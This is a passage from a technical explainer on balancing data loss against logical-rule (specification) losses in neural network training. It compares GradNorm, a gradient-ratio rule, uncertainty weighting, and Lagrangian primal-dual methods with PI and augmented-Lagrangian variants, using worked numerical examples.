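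They also retrained networks with each weight fixed at its average over a GradNorm run. On the smaller dataset, the fixed weights gave lower errors than GradNorm on two of three tasks. On the larger dataset, one of the two network designs did better on all three tasks with changing weights. At least part of GradNorm's benefit therefore comes from finding good weights, and a developer could use it to find them with little compute and then keep them fixed.

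On the room photographs, almost any β between 0 and 3 beat equal weights, and about 1.5 worked best, although the weights of one network design became unstable above 2. Chen and colleagues used 0.12 for a synthetic problem with nearly identical tasks.

### GradNorm with a logical rule

For their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues replaced the grid search with GradNorm because the search was slow and the grid was unlikely to contain the best weights. They expected GradNorm to let every logic perform close to its best, making the comparison fairer. Even with GradNorm, accuracy still collapsed on one CIFAR-10 rule, where five of the eight logics ended below 20%.

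β still had to be chosen, along with the batch size, the learning rate, the network design and the settings of the counterexample search. Flinkow and colleagues concluded that so many settings make it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to say which logic is best in general. They also introduced GradNorm and the counterexample search in the same revision, so the improvement over their 2023 results cannot be credited to either one alone.

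Unlike the losses GradNorm was designed for, a specification loss can start near zero. The loss for the digit rule does, because an untrained network already obeys the rule. GradNorm divides each loss by its initial value, so if L_C rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the ratio for the rule is 100. If half of the task loss remains and β = 1, the balance point for λ is then 200 times the ratio of the gradients' lengths. Nearly all the weight would go to the rule, which would push the network back towards constant output.

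Chen and colleagues suggest replacing an unreliable initial loss with a theoretical one, which for cross-entropy over ten digits is ln 10, or 2.30. For a fuzzy specification loss, an obvious candidate is its maximum value, 1. Another solution is to train on data alone at first and record the initial specification loss when this warm-up ends. Flinkow and colleagues used a 10-epoch warm-up for two of their rules.

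A loss that never falls can end up with too large a weight. In a test on photographs of faces, Chen and colleagues found that two tasks, detecting glasses and judging head pose, quickly settled on always predicting the most common answer. They warn that GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of such tasks. It would do the same for a rule that contradicts the data. If the specification loss stays at its initial value while the task loss falls to 1% of its own, the balance point for λ at β = 1 is 100 times the ratio of the gradients' lengths. A weight that large could severely damage accuracy without making the rule hold.

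When the rule holds on a whole batch, the DL2 and fuzzy losses and their gradients are zero. The average gradient length is then half of G_P, r_P is 2, and the target length for the task gradient is 2^(β−1) times its current length. With β = 1, the weights do not change. With a smaller β, the task's weight shrinks and the rescaling raises the rule's weight for as long as the rule holds. With a larger β, the task's weight grows and the rule's weight falls. The rule's weight at the next violation therefore depends on β and on how long the rule has held.

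### The gradient-ratio rule

In their 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues use a simpler method inspired by GradNorm. At each step they set:

λ = ρ · ‖∇L_P‖ / ‖∇L_C‖

The method does not use initial losses or training rates, and the weight needs no learning rate of its own. Multiplying ∇L_C by this λ gives a vector ρ times as long as the task gradient. With ρ = 1 the two vectors would be equally long, as at GradNorm's balance point with β = 0. Flinkow and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.5 for every logic, rule and dataset so that each logic would influence training to a comparable degree.

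With ρ = 0.5, if the task gradient has length 2.0 and the specification gradient has length 0.05, λ is 0.5 × 2.0/0.05 = 20. If the specification gradient shrinks to 0.001, λ rises to 1,000. The weighted specification gradient has length 1.0 in both cases. At this ρ, λ exceeds 1 whenever the specification gradient is less than half as long as the task gradient, although the paper's main text describes λ as a number between 0 and 1.

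Gradients as short as 0.001 can easily occur late in training. Flinkow and colleagues used batches of 512 images for MNIST. If the network violates the specification near only one of these images, and that image's specification gradient has length 0.5, the average over the batch has length 0.5/512, or about 0.001. The ratio rule then scales this gradient up until the single image has half as much influence on the update as the task loss of all 512 images.

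With this method, the scale of L_C doesn't affect the update, because multiplying L_C by 1,000 multiplies its gradient by 1,000 and divides λ by 1,000. For a single image and a rule with a single comparison, DL2 and the fuzzy comparison produce identical updates, because their gradients differ only in length.

The logics still weight the images within a batch differently. If two images violate d ≤ 0.1, one with d = 0.15 and the other with d = 0.9, DL2 has a slope of 1 for both. The fuzzy loss has a slope of 3.2 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so it gives the slight violation 16 times as much influence as the severe one. The ratio rule does not change this imbalance, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch.

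Setting the length of the logical loss gradient to ρ‖∇L_P‖ also discards information about how badly the network breaks the rule overall. A rule broken by a wide margin on every image gets a gradient of the same length as a rule broken slightly on one image. Flinkow and colleagues did not vary ρ, so their experiments do not show whether 0.5 is a good value or whether one value suits every logic.

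### When the rule already holds

If the search finds no violation in the batch, DL2 and the fuzzy logics have a specification gradient of zero, and the formula for λ divides by zero. In floating-point arithmetic the result is infinity, which gives "not a number" when multiplied by a loss of zero. One such value in an update can corrupt every parameter of the network.

A developer can prevent this in several ways:

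- Skip the specification loss for that batch, which amounts to setting λ to 0.
- Add a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 10⁻⁸ and a task gradient of length 2.0, λ becomes 10⁸, which is harmless when it multiplies a gradient of exactly zero.
- Cap λ. With a cap of 100, a specification gradient of length 0.001 contributes 0.1 to the update instead of 1.0, so a few leftover violations can no longer take over a large share of the step.
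- Use a moving average of λ over recent steps, together with one of the other measures. This smooths out sudden jumps, but it can make the rule's share of the update exceed ρ. If the average is 20 and the specification gradient suddenly lengthens from 0.05 to 0.5, the rule contributes 10, five times the length of a task gradient of 2.0.

Not every logic needs these measures. The logic named after Signal Temporal Logic and the Quantitative Linear Logic that Flinkow and colleagues introduce in the 2026 paper both allow negative losses, and their gradients do not vanish when the rule holds. The ratio rule therefore still scales the rule's gradient to half the length of the task gradient on batches without violations, whereas with DL2 the rule has no effect on such batches. As a result, two logics with the same ρ may not influence training equally.

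### What a ratio below 1 implies

With ρ below 1, the rule cannot reverse the task's progress in a single small step. The following argument is not from the 2026 paper. It needs only the formula for λ and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at least minus the product of their lengths. The inner product of the task gradient with the combined gradient is:

∇L_P · (∇L_P + λ∇L_C) = ‖∇L_P‖² + λ ∇L_P · ∇L_C
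≥ ‖∇L_P‖² − λ‖∇L_P‖‖∇L_C‖
= (1 − ρ)‖∇L_P‖²

The last line follows because λ‖∇L_C‖ equals ρ‖∇L_P‖. A small step of size η against the combined gradient changes the task loss by about −η times this inner product. With ρ = 0.5, the task loss falls at least half as fast as it would without the L_C term, even if the two gradients point in opposite directions. The result still holds with a cap on λ or a constant in the denominator, since both can only make λ smaller.

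The steps have to be small. If the curvature of the task loss is at most M, ordinary gradient descent lowers that loss at any learning rate below 2/M. For the combined update with ρ = 0.5, the same argument guarantees a decrease only at learning rates below about 0.44/M.

The guarantee also limits what the rule can achieve. In the one-parameter problem with task loss (θ − 1)² and rule θ ≤ 0.4, the DL2 penalty has a slope of 1 above 0.4, so λ is 2ρ(1 − θ) and the combined derivative is −2(1 − ρ)(1 − θ). For any ρ below 1, this is negative until θ reaches 1, so the rule only slows training, and θ ends 0.6 above the rule's limit with a task loss of zero. A fixed λ of 1.2 would have brought θ to 0.4. With ρ above 1, the derivative is positive and training pushes θ down to the boundary.

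With ρ below 1, the combined gradient is zero only where the task gradient is zero. Full-batch training therefore cannot settle at a point that trades a higher task loss for better satisfaction of the rule. A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well, and the rule can still steer training towards one that satisfies it. If every such setting breaks the rule, this form of training will not produce a network that satisfies it.

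Practical training does not meet the conditions of the argument. With mini-batches, the inequality holds only within each batch, so the task loss on the whole dataset can still rise. Near the end of training, for example, each batch's task gradient might have length 1.0 while the average over all batches has length only 0.1, because the gradients mostly cancel. If the specification gradient points the same way in every batch, its average contribution is 0.5, which can outweigh the task's by a factor of five.

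The guarantee fails for Adam and its relatives even on the full dataset, because they rescale the update separately for each parameter. Suppose the task gradient is 10 for one parameter and 1 for each of sixteen others, while the rule's weighted gradient is 0 for the first parameter and −1.35 for each of the sixteen. The rule's gradient is half as long as the task's. The sum is 10 for the first parameter and −0.35 for each of the others, so plain gradient descent would lower the task loss. Adam's first step, however, moves every parameter by the same amount η. The change to the first parameter lowers the task loss by 10η, but the changes to the other sixteen raise it by 16η in total, so the task loss increases. Flinkow and colleagues trained with mini-batches and AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the guarantee does not cover their experiments.

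### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, derive the weights from a statistical model of noise. They treat each task as a prediction whose answers contain a fixed amount of noise, and training estimates the amount. For a measured quantity such as depth, the network's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance σ². The negative log-likelihood of the data, up to a constant, is then:

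L/(2σ²) + log σ

where L is the squared error. A noisier task has a larger σ² and so a smaller weight. The logarithm penalises large variances, because training could otherwise make the whole loss vanish by letting σ grow. Kendall and colleagues note that weights learned without such a penalty quickly go to zero.

For classification they divide the network's scores by σ² before converting them to probabilities. After an approximation that is exact at σ = 1, the loss is L/σ² + log σ, where L is the usual cross-entropy. Treating the specification loss like a squared error gives the total:

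L_P/σ_P² + L_C/(2σ_C²) + log σ_P + log σ_C

Gradient descent adjusts the two variances along with the network's parameters. In practice it adjusts log σ², which can take any value and avoids division by zero.

If the losses are held fixed, the total is lowest at σ_P² = 2L_P and σ_C² = L_C. Each loss then has a weight of 1/(2L), so that:

λ = L_P / L_C

Substituting these variances into the total gives ½·log L_P + ½·log L_C plus a constant. Uncertainty weighting therefore minimises the product of the two losses, provided the variances adjust as fast as the losses change. Like the ratio rule, it is unaffected by units, since multiplying L_C by 1,000 only adds a constant to its logarithm.

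Kendall and colleagues say that their loss prevents the weights from converging to zero. The weight 1/(2L) is positive for any finite loss, but the weight of a rule relative to the data can still become negligible. If the network fits the training data down to a cross-entropy of 0.01 while L_C stays at 0.5, λ is 0.02, and it falls further as the task loss falls. The method gives the least weight to the rule that the network breaks most persistently, because it treats the remaining loss as noise. That treatment is sensible for blurred depth measurements, whose errors no network could predict, but a logical rule contains no measurement noise, so a high specification loss means that the network is breaking the rule.

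At the other extreme, a specification loss close to zero makes λ very large. If the loss reaches exactly zero, the total loss has no minimum, because log σ_C falls without limit as σ_C shrinks toward zero. A developer would again need a cap.

In the one-parameter problem, when the variances track the current values, λ is (1 − θ)²/(θ − 0.4) above the boundary at θ = 0.4. The task gradient and the weighted rule gradient cancel at θ = 0.6, but this balance is unstable. At θ = 0.8, λ is only 0.1 and θ rises to 1, where λ is zero. At θ = 0.5, λ is 2.5 and θ falls to 0.4, where λ grows without limit. Training therefore ends with either the data fitted perfectly or the rule satisfied, depending on where θ starts.

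The evidence from image tasks is mixed. Kendall and colleagues trained a network on street scenes to label pixels, separate individual objects and estimate depth. Pixel labelling scored 50.1% with equal weights, 62.8% with approximately optimal fixed weights and 63.4% with uncertainty weighting (higher is better). Chen and colleagues found that uncertainty weighting trained quickly at first on their synthetic problems but then deteriorated, because the weights grew as the losses fell and raised the effective learning rate. On larger versions of the face photographs, uncertainty weighting had a 38.1% error rate for recognising gender, compared with 18.6% for equal weights and 14.4% for GradNorm. Each paper found its own method to be the best, and neither tested a logical rule.

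### How far the methods disagree

*Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey of methods for labelling images pixel by pixel, compares the two older methods, GradNorm and uncertainty weighting. GradNorm is designed to make tasks learn at a similar pace and does not account for how noisy they are, whereas uncertainty weighting estimates that noise. With a logical rule, the choice between them can change λ by a factor of thousands.

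The next table applies the three methods to invented but plausible stages of training. The initial losses are 2.30 for the task and 0.50 for the rule. The GradNorm column gives the balance point for β = 1, and the ratio rule uses ρ = 0.5.

| Stage | L_P | L_C | ‖∇L_P‖ | ‖∇L_C‖ | GradNorm: λ | Ratio rule: λ | Uncertainty weighting: λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1.15 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 18 | 5 | 2.6 |
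| Rule almost met | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 20 | 50 | 23 |
| Data fitted, rule still broken | 0.023 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The methods differ most in the last row, where the network fits the data but has made no progress on the logical rule. GradNorm raises the rule's weight because the network is learning the rule more slowly than the data. The ratio rule sets the weight to 0.5 because the two gradients have the same length. Uncertainty weighting almost removes the logical rule from training.

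None of the three formulas includes a maximum acceptable specification loss. A developer who needs L_C to stay below a certain level can only try several values of β or ρ, if the method has such a setting, and check the trained networks.

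## Lagrange multipliers and primal-dual training

A developer who knows how much violation is acceptable can write that number into the training problem:

minimise L_P subject to L_C ≤ τ

Instead of choosing λ, the developer chooses a tolerance τ, the largest specification loss they will accept. Training then has to find a weight on the specification loss that meets this tolerance. That weight is a Lagrange multiplier, μ, which rises while the specification loss is above τ and falls while it is below.

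### The training loop

The method combines the two losses in a function called the Lagrangian:

L(N, μ) = L_P + μ·(L_C − τ), with μ ≥ 0

For a fixed μ, the Lagrangian is the weighted sum with λ = μ, minus a constant μτ that does not affect the gradient. For a fixed network N, its maximum over μ depends on whether N meets the tolerance. If L_C exceeds τ, the Lagrangian grows without limit as μ grows. If L_C is at or below τ, the maximum is L_P, reached at μ = 0. The network that minimises this maximum is therefore the one with the lowest task loss among those that meet the tolerance.

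Training approximates this by alternating two updates, usually starting from μ = 0:

1. With μ fixed, take a gradient descent step on the network's parameters to lower L_P + μ·L_C.
2. With the network fixed, set μ to max(0, μ + s·(L_C − τ)), where s is the multiplier's step size.

The update of μ is a gradient ascent step, because the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to μ is L_C − τ. Optimisation researchers call the network's parameters the primal variables and the multipliers the dual variables, so the method is called primal-dual training. If s = 0, μ never changes, and the method is equivalent to training with a fixed weight on L_C.

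Primal-dual training takes only slightly longer than training with a fixed weight because the descent step already computes L_C. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, found that it added 5.2% to a run of a few seconds and 1.6% to a run of eight minutes.

The one-parameter problem, with task loss (θ − 1)² and rule θ ≤ 0.4, shows the loop at work. Let τ = 0 and s = 1, and suppose that each round finds the exact minimum, θ = 1 − μ/2, before updating μ:

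| Round | μ | θ | L_C | L_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.28 |
| Limit | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |

Each round halves the distance between μ and the threshold of 1.2. If the task loss were (θ − 2)², μ would approach 3.2 with the same settings.

### The multiplier as a price

The final μ also measures how sensitive the task loss is to the rule's tolerance. In the one-parameter problem, the best θ for a tolerance τ is 0.4 + τ, which gives a task loss of (0.6 − τ)². The slope of this loss with respect to τ is −2(0.6 − τ), or −μ. The multiplier is therefore the rate at which the task loss falls as the developer loosens the tolerance, or rises as the developer tightens it.

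The multiplier ends at 1.2 when τ = 0 and at 1.0 when τ = 0.1. Raising τ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the task loss from 0.36 to 0.25, or by 1.1 per unit of τ. If the multiplier ends at zero, the tolerance does not raise the task loss, so the developer could tighten it. The multiplier measures the effect on task loss only for small changes in τ and, like λ, it depends on the logic.

### A tolerance in place of a weight

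Ramirez and colleagues compared how hard it is to set a fixed weight λ and the multiplier's step size s. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points in the plane and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, for λ and for s. With 15 of the 20 step sizes, the average probability ended within a point of 70% and accuracy was 84%. None of the fixed weights brought the average that close to 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%.

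The successful runs ended with μ at about 1.83, between those two weights, so a finer grid would probably have found a good λ, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. The five failed runs all had step sizes too small for μ to reach 1.83 in the available time. In a separate test, a bisection search over λ took seven full training runs to find a digit classifier with about half of its parameters active.

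They also argue that stating a tolerance τ makes developers more accountable. Anyone can check whether a network meets it, and a developer who raises τ visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering the weight λ relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like ordinary tuning.

This advantage is weaker for logical rules than for an average probability, because a specification loss rarely has a natural unit. The two-output violation from the first section has a loss of 0.25 in DL2 and 0.5 in Gödel logic, so it would meet a tolerance of 0.3 in DL2 but exceed it in Gödel logic. An average loss of 0.01 could also come from a violation of 0.01 on every image or a violation of 1 on one image in a hundred, and constraint security would be very different in the two cases.

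In both DL2 and the fuzzy logics, a tolerance of zero requires that the search find no violation. These losses are never negative, so at τ = 0 the update can raise μ but never lower it. If early training pushes μ too high, it stays there. The logic named after Signal Temporal Logic avoids this because its loss can be negative.

In every logic, the tolerance applies only to the counterexamples that the search finds. A weak search underestimates L_C, which slows the growth of μ or even lowers it, so a network may appear to meet the tolerance while breaking the rule.

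### One multiplier or many

A single multiplier controls the average specification loss over the data, so a network can meet the tolerance while failing on a whole class. If a digit classifier has a loss of 0.5 on every image of a 7 and zero on all other digits, the average is about 0.05, which would satisfy a tolerance of 0.05 even though the network breaks the rule on every 7. A separate multiplier for each class would keep raising the weight on the 7s. One multiplier per image would prevent low losses on some images from offsetting high losses on others.

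The difficulty is the amount of data behind each update. For one rule on MNIST with batches of 512 images, the numbers are:

| | Multipliers | Updates of each per epoch | Images behind each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per rule | 1 | 117 | 512 |
| Per class | 10 | 117 | about 51 |
| Per image | 60,000 | 1 | 1 |

Storing 60,000 per-example multipliers takes little memory, but each is updated only 20 times in a 20-epoch run. Per-class multipliers also become noisy when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, many have no images in a batch of 512.

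Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, distinguish requirements on an average from pointwise requirements, which must hold for almost every input. Their Lagrangian has one multiplier for each average requirement and one per training example for each pointwise requirement. The per-example multipliers give no weight for a new example. For networks that solve many instances of an optimisation problem, *Self-Supervised Primal-Dual Learning for Constrained Optimization* (2022) describes a solution in which a second network predicts the multipliers from the instance. Training alternates between the two networks.

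If the tolerance is zero, a developer doesn't need a separate multiplier for each example. Losses that are never negative sum to zero only if every loss is zero, so one constraint on the sum is equivalent to one constraint per example. *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* (Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, 2019) uses this to keep one multiplier per rule. In one of the paper's tasks, with about 557,000 rules and 295,000 training examples, a multiplier for every rule-example pair would have required about 164 billion numbers. The equivalence fails for any tolerance above zero, because the average loss can then be within the tolerance even if a few examples have large violations.

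### Logical rules as hard constraints

Nandwani and colleagues applied the method to rules about the labels a network predicts for text. They translate formulas with fuzzy logic, much as described earlier. For the rule "if a word is the name of an organisation, it is a noun or a preposition", one of their translations compares the probability of "organisation" with the total probability of the two permitted parts of speech. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

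Training starts with a warm-up on the data alone. The multipliers are then updated once for every l updates of the network, and l grows by a fixed amount each time, so the network has more time to adapt to each new set of multipliers. Nandwani and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a local min-max point, where the network's parameters locally minimize the Lagrangian for the current multipliers, and no small change in the multipliers increases the Lagrangian once the network has adjusted to it.

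The experiments cover several tasks, including semantic role labelling and entity typing. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom in a sentence and is scored by F1. Entity typing assigns types such as "library" to named things and is scored by mean average precision, which is higher when the network ranks the correct types first. The table compares ordinary training with training on the rules.

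| Task and share of training data | Score: data only | Score: with rules | Violations: data only | Violations: with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role labelling, 1% | 63.0 | 66.2 | 14,857 | 9,406 |
| Role labelling, 10% | 76.0 | 77.2 | 7,704 | 5,836 |
| Entity typing, 5% | 68.6 | 80.1 | 22,715 | 25 |
| Entity typing, 100% | 70.5 | 82.8 | 22,359 | 12 |

Their formulation treats the rules as hard constraints, but the role-labelling network still broke them thousands of times. Some of the rules refer to the grammatical structure of the sentence, which the network does not receive at test time, so it must learn some parsing to obey them. Meeting a constraint on training examples also does not guarantee that it holds on new ones.

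The specification loss needs no labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled text. An entity-typing network trained on 10% of the labels, with the remaining examples unlabelled, scored 83.8, slightly more than the network trained on all the labels. Nandwani and colleagues suspect this is because of errors in the labels, which break one set of the rules 634,544 times.

They also compared the learned multipliers with a fixed λ. The best λ performed similarly, but finding it took an extensive search, and the results varied a lot with its value. The best fixed value was the average of the learned multipliers. As with GradNorm, then, much of the benefit comes from finding a good weight in one run, and the final network is not necessarily better than one trained with a well-chosen constant.

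In *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict the error of a computation from the number of bits it uses for each variable. A rule on pairs of examples requires that if one configuration uses at least as many bits as another for every variable, its predicted error is no larger. The training loop updates the multipliers once per epoch, using violations summed over the training set. Fioretto and colleagues report that this method imposed the rule without sacrificing accuracy.

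Among the studies in this section, only Nandwani and colleagues translate logical formulas with a differentiable logic, and they apply the formulas at the training inputs without searching for counterexamples. Most of the evidence on how the multipliers behave, including the results that follow, comes from constraints on fairness or network size, which are simpler to measure than a worst case over an ε-ball.

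### Overshoot and oscillation

The multiplier μ adds up every violation since training began. It keeps growing while the network is still adapting, even if it is already large enough to enforce the rule, and it shrinks only after the logical loss drops below the tolerance. The network therefore alternates between satisfying the rule by too wide a margin and by too narrow a one.

In the one-parameter problem, let τ = 0.1, so that the best θ is 0.5 and the right multiplier is 1.0. This time, s is 1 and the network takes a single gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 after each update of μ. If θ starts at 1, μ passes 1.0 at the third step and reaches 1.77 at the sixth. By then θ has fallen below 0.5, and the next step takes it to just under 0.4. The multiplier takes about 16 more steps to return to 1.0, and during that time θ mostly stays below 0.5, where the task loss is higher than necessary.

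Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, borrow a remedy from control engineering, the proportional-integral (PI) controller. Write e for the current excess, L_C − τ. The update becomes:

μ ← max(0, μ + s·e + κ·(e − previous e))

The new term is negative when the violation is shrinking, so it slows the growth of μ before the tolerance is met. With κ = 4 in the example above, μ rises through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, halving its distance to 1.0 at every step, while θ approaches 0.5 from above. This value suits the example exactly, but in a real network a developer has to tune κ. If κ is too small, μ still overshoots somewhat, and if it is too large, the network may not meet the tolerance by the end of training.

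Sohrabi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 while limiting several of its layers to 30% of their full density. With ordinary ascent, the layers ended between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit, and this unnecessary pruning reduced test accuracy to 84.1%, compared with 86.2% for the PI update, which kept the layers between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above. In a small classification problem with known multipliers, only the PI update found the correct values among the methods they tested, although they tuned each alternative with a grid search.

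Momentum, which often speeds up gradient descent, makes the problem worse. Sohrabi and colleagues show that positive momentum corresponds to a negative κ, so μ grows faster when the violation is shrinking.

Another remedy is a dual restart, which resets μ to zero as soon as the constraint holds with some margin. It reached 85.3% in the CIFAR-10 test, with layers up to 1.2 points over the limit. But a restart depends on knowing that the constraint really holds. In property-driven training, a single batch in which the search happened to find few violations would erase a multiplier built up over many epochs.

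### Noisy violations and impossible rules

Since each batch contains different images, L_C fluctuates even when the network does not change. The PI update is especially sensitive to this because it multiplies the difference between two noisy numbers by κ. Sohrabi and colleagues ran into the problem with a classifier that had to give ten demographic groups equal rates of positive predictions. They updated the multipliers only once per epoch, using the violation on the whole training set, but the multipliers were still unstable. Applying κ to a moving average of the violation fixed this, and training accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 89% for ordinary ascent.

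All of their constrained runs ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%, compared with 20% without constraints. They suspect it could not fall further because the constraint gradients of different batches pointed in different directions. For a rule over an ε-ball, an exact measurement of the violation once per epoch would also require a counterexample search around every training image, which takes about as much computation as all the searches in an ordinary epoch. Averaging over recent batches takes almost no extra computation, but the average includes measurements of earlier versions of the network.

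Some tolerances are impossible to meet, because the rules contradict each other or because the network is too small. The multiplier then grows as long as training continues. Suppose a developer adds the rule θ ≥ 0.6 to the rule θ ≤ 0.4. Their combined DL2 loss is at least 0.2 for every θ. At τ = 0 and s = 1, the exact loop reaches θ = 0.6 in the third round and stays there while μ rises by 0.2 per round, to about 20 by round 100. If the developer then switched to gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, one step from just above 0.6 would move θ to about −1.35, where the task loss is 5.5 instead of 0.16.

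*Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (2021) shows the same pattern in a training curve. While the network violates the constraint, the multiplier grows and the loss can rise until the constraint holds again. Ramirez and colleagues suggest using a multiplier that never stops growing as a diagnostic, since it often means the constraint is infeasible. Capping μ limits the damage, but the run then amounts to training with a fixed weight equal to the cap. In the example, raising τ to 0.2 makes the problem solvable with a multiplier of 0.8.

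### Networks that the plain loop cannot keep

The loop changes the weight during training, but at each moment it still minimises a weighted sum, so it has the same weakness on a non-convex front as a fixed weight. Take the three networks A, B and C from the section on fixed weights, with task and specification losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). With τ = 0.6, B is the right choice, but no weight selects it. Below μ = 1 the loop selects A, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.4, so μ rises. Above μ = 1 it selects C, which is 0.6 below the tolerance, so μ falls. The loop keeps switching between A and C, and the developer gets whichever network is current when training stops.

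Over a long run, the loop spends about 60% of its time on A and 40% on C. Choosing randomly between the two in those proportions would give an average specification loss of exactly 0.6 and an average task loss of 0.4, which is lower than B's task loss of 0.6. But each network used would be either A, which breaks the tolerance, or C, which has the highest task loss.

The standard remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty of strength c to the excess. When μ is zero, it equals:

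L_P + (c/2)·max(L_C − τ, 0)²

With c = 10, the objective is 5 × 0.4² = 0.8 for network A, 0.6 for B and 1.0 for C. The method selects B, and because B meets the tolerance exactly, μ stays at zero and the loop settles. Any c above 7.5 gives the same result. With τ = 0.7, A's excess is 0.3 and c has to be above 13.3, so a developer cannot know in advance how large c must be.

For a general μ the function is:

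L_P + (1/2c)·(max(μ + c·(L_C − τ), 0)² − μ²)

The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is the task gradient plus the specification gradient times max(μ + c·(L_C − τ), 0). The weight on the rule therefore has a slow part, μ, which accumulates past violations, and a fast part, c·(L_C − τ), which responds to the current one. In the one-parameter problem with τ = 0, c = 10, exact minimisation and a multiplier step size of 10, θ is 0.5 after the first round, 0.417 after the second and 0.403 after the third. The squared penalty without a multiplier would stay at 0.5 at this strength, and in the earlier table it needed a weight of 100 to reach 0.406.

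Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, explain why the augmented Lagrangian helps in non-convex problems. At a solution of the constrained problem, the plain Lagrangian may curve downwards in a direction that breaks the constraint, in which case gradient descent moves away from the solution. Under standard regularity conditions, a large enough penalty coefficient c makes each strict local solution a local minimum of the augmented Lagrangian.

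They also prove that the PI update is closely related. The PI multiplier is a running sum of past violations plus κ times the current violation, so it has the same two parts as the weight above, with κ replacing c. For constraints of the form L_C = τ, the two methods produce identical sequences of networks if they start from matching values. For L_C ≤ τ, the sequences differ, but the methods can settle at the same solutions.

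The equivalence holds only if the network takes one gradient step per update of μ. With several steps, the PI weight stays fixed between updates, while the augmented Lagrangian recomputes the violation at every step. Nandwani and colleagues increase the number of steps per update, so a loop like theirs would need the augmented Lagrangian itself. It would also need an explicit tolerance in the penalty, because their losses, like DL2's, cannot fall below zero.

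A very large c is also harmful. In the one-parameter problem, c = 10 lowers the upper limit on stable learning rates from 1 to 0.17. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the schedules that optimisation researchers already use for c, such as raising it only when the violation is no longer shrinking fast enough.

Ramirez and colleagues tested the damped loop on a problem that no fixed weight can solve, minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ τ for x between 0 and π/2. A weighted sum of the two functions is always lowest at one end of this range, where x either violates the constraint as much as possible or has the highest possible cost. The PI loop found the correct x for all eight values of τ they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. Without the extra term, the loop oscillated or got stuck at an end.

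### What duality theorems assume and prove

Minimising the Lagrangian for any fixed μ gives a value no higher than the task loss of the best network that meets the tolerance, since μ·(L_C − τ) is zero or negative for that network. The loop can reach the highest of these lower bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the true optimum. In the three-network example, the highest bound is 0.4, at μ = 1, and the true optimum is 0.6, so the gap is 0.2. When the gap is zero, replacing the constraint with the plain Lagrangian's weighted penalty does not change the optimal value.

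Chamon and Ribeiro prove that the duality gap in constrained learning can be small even though neural network training is not convex. They assume that the losses are convex functions of the network's outputs and that the network belongs to, or can closely approximate, a convex class of functions, meaning a class that contains every weighted average of any two of its functions.

In the three-network example, if a network could output 60% of A's answer plus 40% of C's, convexity would guarantee it a task loss of at most 0.4 and a specification loss of at most 0.6. It would do at least as well as B on the rule and better on the data, so the gap that B creates would disappear. Chamon and Ribeiro find that the error depends on how rich the set of networks is and how strict the requirements are. Richness matters because a large network can come close to such averages, while a small one often cannot.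 The error raises the task loss but does not weaken the constraints.

They also show that, with enough training examples, the network's task loss on new data is close to the best possible and its average requirements hold to within a small margin. Pointwise requirements hold on all but a small share of inputs. The number of examples needed for the constrained problem is proportional to (d + log(1/p))/a², where a is the allowed error, p is the chance of failure and d measures the complexity of the class of functions. The same formula applies to learning without constraints, so the constraints do not make the statistical part of the problem harder. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many examples, and for large networks d is typically so big that the bound is of little practical use.

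Several differentiable logics violate the convexity assumption. DL2's penalty for the digit rule is convex in the outputs, but its "or" multiplies two losses, and such a product is not convex. If one network breaks only the first side of an "or" by 2 and another breaks only the second side by 2, both have a loss of 0, but a network with outputs halfway between theirs breaks both sides by 1 and has a loss of 1. The fuzzy comparison is not convex either, because its slope shrinks as the violation grows. The theorem does not cover rules built from these parts, although the loop may still work for them.

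*AL-CoLe* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to the augmented Lagrangian. With enough samples, the gap can be made arbitrarily small, whereas Chamon and Ribeiro's result leaves an approximation error that more data cannot remove. This stronger result assumes strong duality (a duality gap of zero) for both the original problem and its version on the training data. None of these results guarantees that stochastic gradient descent will find the minimum the theorems describe.

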